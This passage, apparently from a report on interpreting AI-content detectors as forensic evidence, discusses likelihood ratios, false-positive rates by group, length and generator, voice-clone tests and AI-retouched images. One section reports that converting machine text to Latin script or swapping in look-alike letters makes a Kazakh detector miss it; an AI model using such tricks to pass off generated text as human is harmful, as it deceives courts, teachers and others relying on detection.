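| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TMR | 81.4% | 52.2% | 0.64 |
| Desklib | 59.3% | 68.6% | 1.2 |
| Fakespot | 25.5% | 35.2% | 1.4 |
| OpenAI's GPT-2 detector | 11.8% | 19.6% | 1.7 |
| Binoculars, threshold set on Kazakh text | 0.8% | 50.3% | about 60 |
| mDeBERTa trained on Kazakh, threshold set on Kazakh text | 0.8% | 98.8% | about 120 |

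A flag from TMR is weak evidence that a person wrote the passage. TMR's AUROC is 0.292, so it usually ranks human text above machine text, and moving the threshold would not fix this ranking. A conversion that preserves the order of the scores could do little except give nearly every passage an LR close to 1. TMR also behaved differently on short passages. It flagged only 14.2% of 50-word human excerpts, while Fakespot flagged 87.6% of them.

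In a final check of 52 human passages, Ozaman, a native speaker, judged only 33 to be sound. Many of the others were cut off or read like machine translation. But TMR flagged 28 of the 33 sound passages, so poor data can't explain its failure.

The last two rows show that detection in Kazakh can work well. The figure of 120 is uncertain because the 95% interval for mDeBERTa's false-positive rate runs from 0.1% to 3.7%. The model's apparent performance also partly reflects the collection, in which the human passages are excerpts from published pages and the machine passages are complete compositions. For example, 86% of the human test passages contain digits, compared with 28% of the machine ones. The detector flagged 2.4% of human passages without digits and 0.6% of those with them, although the 2.4% represents only about five passages.

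Changing the script of machine-written text can make a detector miss it. Kazakhstan is moving from the Cyrillic alphabet to a Latin one. When Ozaman converted machine-written passages to Latin letters, the same mDeBERTa detector identified none of them. Replacing a tenth of the eligible Cyrillic letters with Latin look-alikes lowered its detection rate from 99.0% to 63.3%.

Applying error rates from one script to another can overstate the evidence that a person wrote a text. Using the Cyrillic rates, the LR for an unflagged text is (1 − 0.988)/(1 − 0.008), or about 1/80. In Latin script, the detector misses every machine-written passage, so the LR for an unflagged text is at least 1. An expert who applied the Cyrillic rates to a machine-written Latin text would report fairly strong evidence that a person wrote it, even though the result doesn't support that conclusion.

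### Image files and recording sessions

Image detectors can also learn accidental differences in file format between authentic and synthetic training images. If 90% of the authentic images are compressed JPEG files and only 10% of the synthetic ones are, then by the formula for an ideal classifier's logit, the lack of compression alone multiplies the odds of "synthetic" by 0.9/0.1 = 9, and its presence divides them by 9. The detector could then flag a photographer's uncompressed original as synthetic and miss a fake that a messaging app had compressed.

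Resizing, subject matter and phone-camera smoothing would have similar effects if the real and synthetic training images differ in them. Developers can reduce such differences by generating a synthetic partner for each real image and saving both at the same size and in the same format. Errors could arise from these differences, but only tests on a particular detector can show how large they are.

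Yang and colleagues ran a control test on speech that compared two genuine sessions from the same person. For one speaker, JA, the vowel in "book" separated genuine speech from clones with a Cllr of 0.258 and an equal error rate of 5.8%. It separated JA's two genuine sessions with a Cllr of 0.512 and an equal error rate of 16.8%. The clones were easier to distinguish for all six speakers, but the method also responds to time, health or recording conditions.

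Yang and colleagues left out the population model used in voice comparison because it describes differences between speakers, whereas genuine and cloned speech differ in origin and in how much they vary. The population model would also cancel out, because dividing a sound's probabilities under the genuine and cloned models by its probability among other speakers leaves the ratio between them unchanged. It therefore can't correct for differences between sessions, so the genuine model has to include them.

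Background noise may be part of what the method detects. The Cllr for genuine against cloned speech was between 0.21 and 0.31 for the four YouTube speakers, and 0.42 and 0.44 for the two speakers with clean studio recordings. Yang and colleagues suggest that noise in the source recordings may make clones less accurate, and those inaccuracies would be a real sign of cloning. But a genuine recording with unusual noise might also look less genuine. Six speakers are too few to separate these explanations.

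Experts would often face a genuine recording from a second session, but neither comparison tested one against the model of the clones. The genuine model and the recordings used to make the clones both came from the first session. A second-session recording might fit both models badly, and the ratio could then favour either one, causing a false alarm if it favoured the clone model. A clone made from the same session as the expert's reference recordings might share their room and microphone effects, which could cause a miss. Telephone compression poses a similar risk when only one class contains it, which fits Phonexia's experience with telephone speech.

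## Which authentic material should a score be compared with?

A detector that flags too many texts of a certain kind can still provide sound evidence, as long as the expert knows how often it flags authentic texts of that kind. The evidence becomes unreliable when the expert uses a false-positive rate measured on other kinds of text. To account for typicality, the expert must therefore decide which authentic texts are similar enough to the questioned one.

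### One flag, three likelihood ratios

Suppose a detector flags 80% of synthetic texts and 1% of authentic ones, so a flag has an LR of 80. Suppose also that one in 20 authentic texts comes from a group of writers, perhaps people using a second language, whose texts the detector flags 12% of the time. It flags the other authentic texts 0.42% of the time, which gives the overall rate of 1% (0.05 × 12% + 0.95 × 0.42% ≈ 1%).

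| Authentic texts used for comparison | Share flagged | LR of a flag | Posterior probability from a prior of 1 in 100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All | 1% | 80 | 45% |
| The group | 12% | 6.7 | 6% |
| Everyone else | 0.42% | 190 | 66% |

An expert who reports a likelihood ratio of 80 overstates the evidence twelvefold if the writer is in the group, and understates it by more than half if the writer is not.

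The pooled LR of 80 is still correct on average, like the LR of 25 for matching fibres. Out of 10,000 authentic texts, the detector wrongly flags 60 of the group's 500 and 40 of the other 9,500. The correct LR is 6.7 for the group and 190 for the others, so the average over the 100 false alarms is (60 × 6.7 + 40 × 190)/100 = 80. But 60% of the wrongly flagged writers belong to the group, and for them an LR of 80 is twelve times too high.

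The example assumes that the detector also catches 80% of synthetic texts written to pass as the group's work. The true share could be higher, but even catching all of them would give an LR of only 1/0.12 = 8.3.

Real differences can be larger. Smirnov (2026), in *Amplifying, Not Learning*, reports that one public detector, at a threshold set for a 1% false-alarm rate, flags 56% of formal student essays by native English speakers. Using 1% instead of 56% as the false-alarm rate for such an essay would overstate the LR of a flag 56-fold, whatever share of machine text the detector catches.

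### Choosing the conditions

*Fusing Stylometric and Embedding Systems to Estimate Authorship Likelihood Ratios in Japanese* writes the LR with a term I for background information, which appears in both probabilities. For a detector score s, this becomes

LR = P(s | synthetic, I) ÷ P(s | authentic, I)

The background information, I, should contain facts that both sides accept, for example that the item is a 900-word application essay in English or a telephone call compressed with a certain codec. The expert then needs synthetic and authentic items with these properties. Application essays may be machine-written more often than other documents, but that affects the court's prior odds, not the LR of the score.

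Speaker recognition already works this way. *Bayesian calibration for forensic evidence reporting* calibrates on pairs of recordings judged similar to the pair in the case. *A Speaker Verification Backend for Improved Calibration Performance across Varying Conditions* (2020) describes trial-based calibration, which fits a new conversion for every comparison, using recordings made in conditions similar to those of the two being compared. *A discriminative condition-aware backend for speaker verification* (2019) describes the approach as successful but says it requires a lot of computation and needs tuning. The amount of computation matters for a system that makes millions of comparisons, but much less for an expert with one case.

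Length, language, genre and codec are usually easy to agree on, but the recording device can be harder. Suppose one side says that a certain phone recorded a video and the other says that a generator made it. The phone is part of the "authentic" account, so the expert can estimate the denominator from genuine videos recorded on the same model of phone. For the numerator, the expert needs generated videos processed as a forger would probably have processed them to look like phone footage.

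An expert must never use the disputed fact itself to choose the authentic set. An expert who kept only essays that the detector had not flagged would get a false-positive rate of zero and an infinite LR for any flag.

Properties of style need care for a different reason, because they are often what the detector measures. Smirnov argues that trained text detectors mostly measure how predictable a text is, as gauged inside the detector's own network. When Smirnov compared human and machine texts that were equally predictable by this measure, the AUROC on unfamiliar generators fell from 0.85 to 0.58. An expert who compared a plainly worded essay only with other plainly worded essays would likewise discard most of the evidence. Whether the writer learned English as an adult is a better basis for choosing the comparison essays, because someone can establish it without looking at the essay in question.

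*Group-Adaptive Threshold Optimization for Robust AI-Generated Text Detection* (2025) sets separate thresholds for different groups of text, and gives long, "highly neurotic" prose as an example of writing that detectors may flag too often. Separate thresholds may make error rates more even across groups. But a personality trait inferred from the prose is a poor basis for choosing comparison texts in court, because a language model can imitate the trait and the two sides are unlikely to agree on it.

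The propositions also determine how much machine help an "authentic" item may contain. Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Watermark in the Classroom*, studied watermarks, which are statistical patterns that a generator hides in its choice of words. A standard watermark test flagged 4% of human essays, but 25.5% after a language model had corrected the grammar. If the course allowed grammar correction, the accused student's essay should be compared with the corrected essays, and using the 4% rate would overstate the LR of a flag about sixfold.

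If the sides disagree about a condition, such as whether the writer belongs to the group in the example, the expert can report both LRs, 6.7 if the writer does and 190 if not. A court that thinks the two equally likely should average the false-positive rates rather than take the midpoint of the LRs. The average rate is (12% + 0.42%)/2 = 6.2%, which gives an LR of 13. The expert should also choose the conditions before running the detector on the questioned item, because choosing afterwards would allow any LR from 6.7 to 190.

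### The person's own earlier work

If the rival proposition is that a particular student wrote the essay, other students' essays are only a substitute for that student's own. Suppose the detector in the example flags 6 of the student's 20 earlier essays. The false-positive rate for this student is about 30%, and the LR of a flag is 0.8/0.3 ≈ 2.7. An expert can make the same calculation with a speaker's other calls or with other photographs from the same camera.

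The authorship of the earlier work has to be undisputed, which is difficult to ensure for anything written since ChatGPT appeared. Xie and colleagues suggest using essays from before then, or later ones backed by writing records, audits or honour-code statements. If a few of the "authentic" essays were in fact machine-written, the detector would flag them, the false-positive rate would look too high and the expert would understate the evidence. Essays from before ChatGPT avoid this problem, but people change, as the comparison of genuine voice recordings made three years apart showed. Schnell proposes supervised writing among other remedies. The origin of supervised work is certain, but time pressure may make it a poor match for an essay written at home over a week.

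There are also rarely enough earlier texts by the same writer to estimate the detector's false-positive rate for that writer. If the true rate for a student were 10%, the detector would still have about a one-in-eight chance of flagging none of 20 earlier essays by that student.

Running the detector on the candidate's earlier work is different from comparing the disputed essay with that work. The methods covered by *Normalisation-Based Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Forensic Authorship Verification* do the latter, and their propositions are that the candidate did or did not write the document. A poor match could therefore mean that a friend wrote it. To use the similarity as evidence of machine origin, the expert would also need scores from machine-written essays, as with a speaker's profile.

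### Calibrating by length

Many detectors average a score over the tokens of a text, and an average over fewer tokens varies more. Suppose 1% of human passages of 200 tokens exceed a threshold. If the scores follow a bell curve, that threshold lies 2.33 standard deviations above the mean. At 50 tokens, a quarter of the length, the standard deviation is twice as large. The same threshold is then 1.16 standard deviations above the mean, and about 12% of human passages exceed it.

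Janga and Zhan (2026), in *How Short Is Too Short?*, derived this result and tested it on passages from Wikipedia, AG News (a collection of news articles) and Amazon reviews, and on passages by two open language models. They cut the passages to between 10 and 200 tokens. With Binoculars as the detector, a threshold meant to flag 5% of human passages at 200 tokens flagged 29.4% at 10 tokens. The equivalent threshold for plain log-likelihood flagged only 1.0% at 10 tokens, because the first few words of any passage are hard for a language model to predict. This makes short human passages look less machine-like and outweighs the extra variation.

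At 200 tokens, Binoculars flagged 59% of machine passages and 6.8% of human ones in the test, so a flag had an LR of about 8.7. At 10 tokens, the same threshold flagged 29.4% of human passages, so the LR of a flag could not exceed 1/0.294 = 3.4, even if the detector flagged every machine passage. Using the 200-token LR for a 10-token passage would therefore overstate the evidence by a factor of at least 2.5.

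Janga and Zhan's remedy is to compare each passage only with human passages of the same length. They calculate

p = (1 + number of human passages scoring at least as high) ÷ (1 + number of human passages)

and flag the passage if p is 5% or less. This is called a conformal p-value. If the questioned passage is human and comes from the same mixture as the reference passages, the chance of a flag is at most 5%, whatever the shape of the score distribution. Over 300 random divisions of the data, the average false-positive rate was between 4.9% and 5.0% for all three detectors at all six lengths.

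This corrects for length but not for genre. The table shows the results for log-likelihood at 50 tokens, with the LR of a flag calculated from the two rates.

| Passages of 50 tokens | Human passages flagged | Machine passages flagged | LR of a flag |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All three sources | 4.9% | 9.7% | 2.0 |
| Wikipedia | 13.2% | 12.3% | 0.93 |
| AG News | 0.8% | 11.9% | about 15 |

The LR of 15 is rough because the 0.8% rate is based on only about four false alarms, but the difference from Wikipedia is far too large to be due to chance. A flag on an encyclopedia entry very slightly favors a human writer, even though the pooled LR of 2 favors a machine. Janga and Zhan say that their guarantee holds for the mixture, not for each source, and that a group such as non-native writers needs its own calibration and test. They did not test non-native writing.

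### A closer match leaves fewer items

Each added condition shrinks the reference set, and a smaller set makes the false-positive rate less predictable. When Janga and Zhan calibrated the log-likelihood detector on 100 human passages of exactly 50 tokens, its true false-positive rate usually fell between 1.9% and 9.8%, depending on which passages they drew. With 1,500 passages, the range narrowed to between 4.3% and 6.0%. But broad conditions can hide differences in error rates. Janga and Zhan also found that with one threshold for all passages from 10 to 100 tokens, Binoculars flagged 10.6% of human passages at 10 tokens and 1.4% at 100.

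A very small reference set can make it impossible to flag any text. A conformal p-value cannot be lower than 1/(m + 1), where m is the number of reference items. A 1% false-alarm rate therefore requires at least 99 human documents, and a 0.1% rate at least 999 (Mandap, Hipolito and colleagues, 2026, *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening*).

Xie and colleagues measured the trade-off in a simulated class where students could use AI to correct grammar but not to expand their essays. They had 385 essays by native speakers and only 5, 15 or 30 by non-native speakers. The AI changed the non-native speakers' essays more, which left a stronger watermark. They aimed for a false-positive rate of 5% and tested on other essays by non-native speakers.

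| Calibration material | False-positive rate with 5 non-native essays | With 15 | With 30 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Non-native essays only | 0% (cannot flag anything) | 0% (cannot flag anything) | 3.4% |
| All essays, counted equally | 12.7% | 12.7% | 11.8% |
| All essays, weighted | 6.4% or 9.7% | 8.4% or 7.9% | 6.6% or 6.7% |

The weighted methods keep the native essays but give more weight to those whose scores are more common among non-native writers. The two figures in each cell come from two ways of estimating the weights. Weighting removed much of the error, though the weights depend on a handful of essays. The detector caught essentially all the expanded essays whenever it could flag anything, so 30 essays from the right group did better than ten times as many from a mixture. When the course allowed heavier editing for readability, counting all essays equally gave a false-positive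 rate of about 5%, and separating the groups would not have helped.

The value of a condition therefore depends on how much it changes the scores. Suppose an expert has 100 authentic texts from the group in the first example and the detector flags 12 of them. The 95% interval for the false-positive rate runs from about 6% to 20%, which puts the LR between 4 and 13. This range is wide, but it is much better than a precise but overstated LR of 80. If the group's rate were 1.2% instead of 12%, pooling would introduce little error and the larger collection would be the better choice.

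### Calibrating token by token

The same averaging problem can occur inside a single text. *Log-Likelihood, Simpson’s Paradox, and the Detection of Machine-Generated Text* (Kempton, Drobnyi and colleagues, 2026) examines detectors that average token scores. In Simpson's paradox, a pattern that holds within every group weakens or reverses in the combined data. For example, a hospital can have better survival rates than another for both mild and severe cases but a worse rate overall, because a larger share of its patients are severe cases.

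Kempton and colleagues sorted tokens into 50 clusters according to the language model's internal representation of the preceding text. In the largest cluster, tokens from GPT-5.4 were more predictable than human tokens, with an average log-likelihood of −1.18 compared with −1.78. In another cluster they were less predictable, averaging −4.65 compared with −4.13 for human tokens. A detector that averages raw log-likelihoods treats a predictable word as a sign of machine origin in both clusters.

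Their remedy is to learn, for each context, one bell curve of token scores for human text and another for the generator's text. Each token then contributes the logarithm of the ratio between the two curves:

score = sum over tokens of ln[P(token score | context, machine) ÷ P(token score | context, human)]

The denominator measures how typical the text is of human writing, which plain log-likelihood does not take into account. (Kempton and colleagues put the human probability in the numerator, which only reverses the sign.) On texts by GPT-5.4, the change raised the AUROC of log-likelihood from 0.56 to 0.92 and that of a token-level version of Fast-DetectGPT from 0.63 to 0.85. At a threshold that flags 1% of human texts, log-likelihood detected 33% of the GPT-5.4 texts instead of 5.7%, so the LR of a flag rose from about 6 to 33. The method improved detection in all 30 comparisons on recent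 generators and peer reviews, but it made two of the detectors slightly worse on text from the older GPT-3.5.

The sum has the form of a log-LR, but it should be converted before it is reported as one. Adding the tokens' contributions assumes that tokens are independent given their contexts, which Kempton and colleagues say is unlikely to hold precisely. If 200 tokens contribute 0.05 each, the sum is 10 and the apparent LR is about 22,000. If neighbouring tokens mostly repeat each other's evidence and only a fifth of the sum is new, the correct LR is about 7. Kempton and colleagues tested how well the sums ranked texts, but not whether their sizes were right.

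They also left out a term for how often each context occurs in human and machine text. This discards some evidence, but it helps in forensic use because a shortage of authentic cover letters in the training data, for instance, would no longer by itself raise the score of every cover letter.

The human curves still come from whatever human texts the developers collected. When Kempton and colleagues left one of eight kinds of writing out of the training data and tested on that kind, the AUROC of the improved log-likelihood on GPT-5.4 text fell from 0.96 to 0.84. The share caught at a 1% false-positive rate fell from 50% to 27% on average and varied widely between kinds of writing. Local calibration improves the score, but the expert still has to choose authentic texts that suit the case.

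### Thresholds and likelihood ratios

Most of this work on AI detectors controls false alarms and does not calculate LRs.

| Method | What it matches or adjusts for | What it produces |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trial-based calibration of voice comparisons | Conditions of both recordings | LR |
| Janga and Zhan | Length | Threshold |
| Xie and colleagues | Permitted AI editing, type of assignment, language background | Threshold |
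| *Group-Adaptive Threshold Optimization for Robust AI-Generated Text Detection* | Group of texts | Thresholds |
| Mandap and colleagues | A specified human population | Alert with a limited false-alarm rate |
| Kempton and colleagues | Context of each token | Sum of log-ratios, tested only for ranking |

A conformal p-value, like a false-positive rate, describes only authentic items, so it does not supply the numerator of the LR. Mandap and colleagues add that an alert means only that a text is unusual compared with the human population used for calibration. People outside that population can also write such texts, so an alert alone cannot establish AI authorship.

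Equal false-positive rates do not make flags equally strong evidence either. With Janga and Zhan's separate thresholds for each length, a flag from Binoculars had an LR of 1.8 at 10 tokens and 8.7 at 200. They withhold a verdict at any length where the detector catches too few machine-written passages. If the user requires it to catch 80%, this rule rules out a verdict at every length up to 200 tokens. A court does not need such a rule, because an LR of 1.8 already shows how weak the evidence is.

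To get an LR from any of these methods, the expert also needs scores from synthetic items that match the authentic ones.

### Where a better comparison does not help

Matching the authentic material corrects one error, using a false-positive rate from a different group's texts or recordings. In the first example, it lowers the LR from 80 to 6.7. This works only if someone knows that the group exists. A 1% false-positive rate could mean that the detector always flags the authentic work of one writer in 100. For those writers, a flag is no evidence of machine origin, even though the pooled LR is 80. An expert can look for such groups by splitting the authentic items in every way the records allow, but most collections do not record a writer's first language, disability or training.

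When no suitable authentic items are available, the expert can widen the conditions for selecting them one at a time and see how much the LR changes. If it stays between, say, 5 and 8, the lack of a close match probably matters little. If it varies between 1 and 80, the score cannot support a definite figure, and the expert should say so. One version of trial-based calibration can withhold a score for a comparison.

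A third difficulty arises when the detector cannot separate synthetic from authentic items within the relevant group. One of Smirnov's detectors could catch 90% of texts from unfamiliar generators only by also flagging 69% of formal human writing from collections it had not been trained on. The LR of a flag at that setting is 0.90/0.69 = 1.3. Calibrating on formal writing gives the expert this LR and so prevents overstatement, but it can't make the evidence stronger. Smirnov proves that if a detector responds only to predictability, its catch rate can exceed the group's false-positive rate by no more than the separation in predictability between the group's writing and machine text.

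Smirnov also found that tuning a detector for formal essays cut the share it flagged from 68% to 42%, but warned that such tuning can shift false alarms to other groups. That risk is serious when a whole university uses the detector. It matters less when an expert calculates an LR for one case, because using formal essays to interpret one writer's score doesn't change anyone else's result.

This overlap depends on the detector. Smirnov found that Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars, which normalise their scores, did not rank formal human writing as more machine-like than informal writing. A detector built on a language model with 8 billion parameters initially flagged 61% of articles from the *New York Times*. With a different threshold, it flagged 16% of the articles and still flagged 90% of machine texts, so a flag has an LR of 5.6 for that kind of journalism.

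## What if the generator is unknown, new or only partly responsible?

Matching the authentic items to the case corrects the denominator of the LR. The numerator needs the same care because "synthetic" also covers many populations. They vary with the program that could have made the item, its settings and any later edits, and each new release adds more.

### Weighting the possible generators

When several generators could have made the item, the numerator is a weighted sum:

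P(s | synthetic, I) = w₁ × P(s | generator 1, I) + w₂ × P(s | generator 2, I) + …

Each weight is the probability that a particular generator made the item if the item is synthetic, and the weights add up to 1. Dividing both sides by P(s | authentic, I) shows that the overall LR is a weighted average of the LRs for the separate generators. Kristanto, Hakim and Yusuf (2025), in *Simplex-Optimized Hybrid Ensemble for Large Language Model Text Detection*, describe machine-written text as a weighted mixture of generators. They treat the same model with a different prompt or settings as a different generator, and note that the weights may be unknown and may change over time.

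The weight given to each possible generator is an assumption about the case, so tests of the detector can't supply it. A program released in March gets no weight if a witness heard the recording in January. If one side alleges that a student used a particular chatbot, that chatbot gets all the weight. Otherwise the expert needs evidence about which programs people were using for such items at the time. Pooling all the available synthetic items also assigns weights, because each generator is then weighted by its share of the collection.

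Suppose a detector flags 95% of items from a familiar generator, 20% of items from a new one and 1% of authentic items.

| Weight on the familiar generator | LR of a flag | Support for "authentic" if there is no flag |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 95 | 20 to 1 |
| 90% | 87.5 | 7.9 to 1 |
| 50% | 57.5 | 2.3 to 1 |
| 0% | 20 | 1.2 to 1 |

If the new generator made the item and the expert uses the familiar generator's rates, the expert will overstate the LR of a flag by a factor of almost five and the strength of the evidence from no flag by a factor of 16. The LR of a flag depends on the catch rates, 95% for the familiar generator and 20% for the new one, while the LR of no flag depends on the miss rates, 5% and 80%, which differ by a larger factor. With the familiar generator's catch rate at 95%, the error is larger for unflagged items whenever the detector catches between 5% and 95% of the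 new generator's items, and larger for flagged items when it catches less than 5%.

Giving the new generator a weight of only 10% barely changes the LR of a flag, but it cuts the support that the lack of a flag gives to "authentic" from 20 to 7.9. Leaving out the new generator can therefore harm a defendant who says that somebody cloned the voice in a recording. If the prosecution's expert tested the detector only on older cloning programs, the lack of a flag will seem to be much stronger evidence against that claim than it is.

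The weights must describe what was known before anyone saw the score. With equal weights, the probability that a synthetic item came from the familiar generator is 50% before a flag and 83% after it. An expert who then treated the familiar generator as the likely source and reported an LR of 95 would be counting the flag twice.

If the two sides can't agree on weights, the expert can report the range of LRs that different weights give, which here is 20 to 95 for a flag. Kristanto and colleagues judge detectors by their worst performance over a set of plausible weights. A cautious expert could similarly report 20 for a flag and 1.2 to 1 for no flag.

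### How much do detectors lose on new generators?

Thakur, Li and Stamp (2026), in *Robustness of AI-Art Detectors under Generator Shift*, measured both kinds of error. They trained five detectors to tell human paintings from images by two older generators, then tested them on 10,000 images from a newer one, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. They generated each new image from a description of a human painting, so that the subjects would match. The LRs below follow from the error rates of three of the detectors.

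| Detector | LR of a flag, older generators | LR of a flag, newer generator | Support for "authentic" without a flag, older generators | Support for "authentic" without a flag, newer generator |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | about 310 | about 300 | about 330 | 2.3 |
| ConvNeXt-Base | 36 | 21 | 35 | 2.2 |
| ResNet-18 | 12 | 5.1 | 13 | 1.6 |

For CLIP, the best of the five, using the older generators' rates would overstate the evidence of authenticity more than 140-fold. Its LR for a flag hardly changed even though the catch rate fell from 99.7% to 56.8%, because the false-positive rate happened to be lower on the second set of human paintings (0.19% instead of 0.32%). At the original false-positive rate, the LR would have fallen to about 180.

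The catch rate also depended on the style of painting. On average, the five detectors caught 76% of the newer generator's images in the style of Japanese woodblock prints but only 34% of its realist ones. The synthetic items therefore have to match the case, just as the authentic ones do, even when the generator is undisputed.

Human experts can show the same pattern. Malinka, Firc and colleagues (2026), in *Same Speaker, Not Human*, asked two practising Czech voice examiners to judge sentences by ear. One correctly accepted all 16 genuine Czech sentences from unaltered recordings. In fully synthetic recordings, this examiner wrongly accepted 3 of 16 sentences generated by YourTTS, a 2022 system, and 12 of 16 generated by ElevenLabs v1, from 2024. This examiner's verdict of "genuine" therefore supported authenticity by about 5 to 1 against the older system and 1.3 to 1 against the newer one.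 The samples are tiny, and the other examiner made the opposite mistake, catching all 16 ElevenLabs sentences but rejecting 11 of the 16 genuine ones.

The decline has continued with more recent image generators. *Certification of Real Images through Calibrated Content Authentication* (Hashmi, Elsayed and colleagues, 2026) tested twenty detectors on ten generators released between December 2022 and May 2026. The best accuracy among detectors available when each generator appeared fell from 99.5% for the 2022 generators to 76% for the 2026 ones. If the false-alarm and miss rates were equal, the LR of a flag would have fallen from about 200 to about 3.

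Some detectors do better on new generators. *FOX*, the detector introduced in *Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection with Embedding-Space Explanations* (2026), had an average AUROC of 96% on 33 generators and 93% on the 14 released after December 2024. *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026) found that excluding a whole family of generators from training lowered a detector's score on a measure of ranking by two to eight points. But a detector can rank images well and still miss many of the AI-generated ones at a fixed threshold. In Thakur and colleagues' test, CLIP missed 43% of the images from the newer generator despite an AUROC of 97%.

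Hashmi and colleagues propose stating which generators a result covers. Their method tries to rebuild an image with each generator on a list and certifies the image as authentic only if none of them can rebuild it faithfully. They set the threshold so that about 1% of a generator's own images would wrongly receive a certificate. Of 3,000 images from Reddit, a 2022 generator failed to reproduce 37%, but generators from 2024 failed on only about 2–3%. If the Reddit images were authentic, a certificate would support authenticity by about 37 to 1 against the 2022 generator and by only 2 or 3 to 1 against the later ones. A certificate gives no measured support against a generator that isn't on the list.

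### Recalibrating for a new generator

An expert who can obtain items from the new generator can correct the LRs with a new score-to-LR conversion, without retraining the detector. Dimitri, Tondi and Barni (2025), in *Enhancing Synthetic Generated-Images Detection through Post-Hoc Calibration*, tested this on a neural network they had trained on 30,000 real and 30,000 generated images of faces and vehicles. The generated images came from four generators, and the network classified about 96% of the test images correctly.

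They first recalibrated the detector on other images from the same four generators, collected from outside sources that may have used different settings. They fitted the conversions on 360 real and 600 generated images and tested them on another 240 real and 600 generated images. On the test images, the Cllr fell from 0.705 to 0.569 with logistic regression and to about 0.58 with two other methods. The AUROC was about 94%, so the detector still ranked the images well.

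They then turned to faces made by Bing's image generator, which the network had never seen. The AUROC was only 76%. Without recalibration, the Cllr on the test images was 4.224, far worse than giving every image an LR of 1. After Dimitri and colleagues fitted new conversions on separate Bing images and real faces, it fell to between 0.85 and 0.91, depending on the method. (The paper gives the numbers of Bing and real images as 240 and 392 in one place and the other way round in another.)

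Dimitri and colleagues suggest that recalibration may make it unnecessary to retrain a detector for each new generator. For a court, recalibration would at least remove most of the misleading likelihood ratios. But the Cllr was still 0.85, only slightly better than no evidence, because recalibration did not improve the detector's poor ranking of texts.

*The Calibrated Deepfake Trust Score (CDTS)* found the same limit on a larger set of face generators. A conversion fitted on generators that the detector handled well had an average calibration error (the typical gap between the stated probability of a fake and the actual frequency) of 0.033 on generators where the AUROC was above 85%, and 0.451 where it was below 60%. About 100 labelled video frames from the target generator reduced this error to between 0.03 and 0.05, even where the detector could barely separate real from fake. The study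 also identified problem generators without labels, by measuring how uncertain the detector's outputs were across a batch of their images. This check would be of limited use in court, where there is usually only one item.

When the generator is unknown, the calibration material should cover several generators. When Negroni and colleagues calibrated each of their five small speech models only on the type of synthetic speech that best showed its target flaw, the combined system's Cllr stayed above 1. Calibrating every model on all the types together lowered it to 0.638 at best. They used equal numbers of recordings of each type, which gave the types equal weight.

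If the expert can't obtain representative items, Malinka and colleagues recommend reporting the origin as inconclusive. Even then, the weighted sum can sometimes at least bound the LR. In the example with equal weights, a flag has an LR of at least 47.5 even if the detector never flags the unknown generator's output, because the familiar generator alone contributes 0.5 × 95. If there is a 10% chance that a synthetic item came from a generator whose output the detector never flags, the lack of a flag can't support authenticity by more than 10 to 1, however good the detector is on everything else.

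### Correcting the threshold

A simpler remedy is to add a constant to every score. Yang, Goenawan and colleagues (2026), in *Your AI-Generated Image Detector Can Secretly Achieve SOTA Accuracy, If Calibrated*, noticed that image detectors often give unfamiliar fakes scores that are too low, so that many fall below the threshold. They start from the formula for an ideal logit. If authentic images stay the same, the logit for the new generator differs from the old one by

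ln[p(x | new generator) ÷ p(x | old generator)] + change in the log prior odds

They then assume that the first term is roughly the same for every image x from the new generator, so they treat the whole difference as a constant and estimate it from about 100 images.

Taken literally, this assumption is very strong, because it implies that a new generator produces nothing the old one couldn't. If the new generator is 100 times as likely as the old one to make each of its images, those images must have been 1% of the old generator's output, since probabilities add up to 1. The assumption about authentic images may also fail, for example when new phones process photographs differently.

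The correction can still work well as an approximation. On one benchmark with eight generators, it raised the average accuracy of a detector called RINE from 82% to 98%, and its accuracy on one of those generators from 53% to 97%. RINE must already have been ranking that generator's images well, but its threshold was in the wrong place. A version that needs no labels did almost as well for RINE, but it lowered another detector's accuracy on another generator from 50% to 40%.

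Better accuracy does not guarantee a calibrated LR. The version with labels uses the threshold with the fewest errors, which is normally where the synthetic and authentic curves cross and the LR is 1. Adding a constant corrects the conversion at that point but does not change its slope.

In the earlier bell-curve example, authentic scores averaged −2 and synthetic scores 4, with a standard deviation of 3. If a new generator's scores average only 1, the best threshold moves from 1 to −0.5, and moving the threshold raises accuracy on a balanced test from 67% to 69%. But the two averages are half as far apart, so the slope of the log-LR should also be halved.

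| Score | LR from the old conversion | LR after adding a constant | Correct LR for the new generator |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 14 | 39 | 6.3 |
| −5 | 1/55 | 1/20 | 1/4.5 |

The constant reduces the overstatement for "authentic" but increases it for "synthetic". Yang and colleagues estimate both curves to find the threshold, so an expert with the same labelled images could calculate an LR from the curves instead.

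### Photographs and texts edited with AI

Some items fit neither "synthetic" nor "authentic". A person may take a photograph and use AI to remove a passer-by, or write an essay and ask a chatbot to polish it. An LR compares only two accounts of how an item was made at a time, so its value depends on which two are compared.

Suppose a detector flags 90% of wholly generated images, 40% of real photographs retouched with AI and 1% of untouched photographs. It flags the photograph in the case.

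| Numerator | Denominator | LR of the flag |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wholly generated | Untouched | 90 |
| Wholly generated | Retouched | 2.25 |
| Retouched | Untouched | 40 |
| Wholly generated | A real photograph, equally likely to be retouched or untouched | 4.4 |
| Generated or retouched, equally likely | Untouched | 65 |

All five LRs are correct. An expert who reports an LR of 90 when the other side admits retouching the photograph overstates the evidence by a factor of 40. The last two rows need weights, as a mixture of generators does, and in these rows the denominator may need them too.

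The expert could instead report all three rates and let the court combine them with its own prior probabilities. Suppose the court gives a 5% probability to a generated image, 25% to a retouched photograph and 70% to an untouched one. After the flag, the probabilities are about 30%, 66% and 5%. The flag makes an untouched photograph unlikely, but retouching remains more probable than generation. If the dispute is about whether a car was in the scene, even "retouched" is too broad, because it covers both brightening the picture and inserting the car.

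The same problem arises with text, such as the grammar-corrected student essays that set off a watermark test. *AI Text Detectors and the Misclassification of Slightly Polished Arabic Text* (2025) used general-purpose language models as detectors. GPT-4o was 99.2% accurate on unpolished articles but 87.0% accurate on articles that another model had polished at a setting of 25%. *MixDetect* (2026) argues that the task for edited text is to measure how heavily AI edited it, which detectors such as Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT were not designed to do. Detectors with a third class for mixed text, such as GPTZero, still give one result for the whole document, but a court may need to know whether AI wrote the disputed paragraph.

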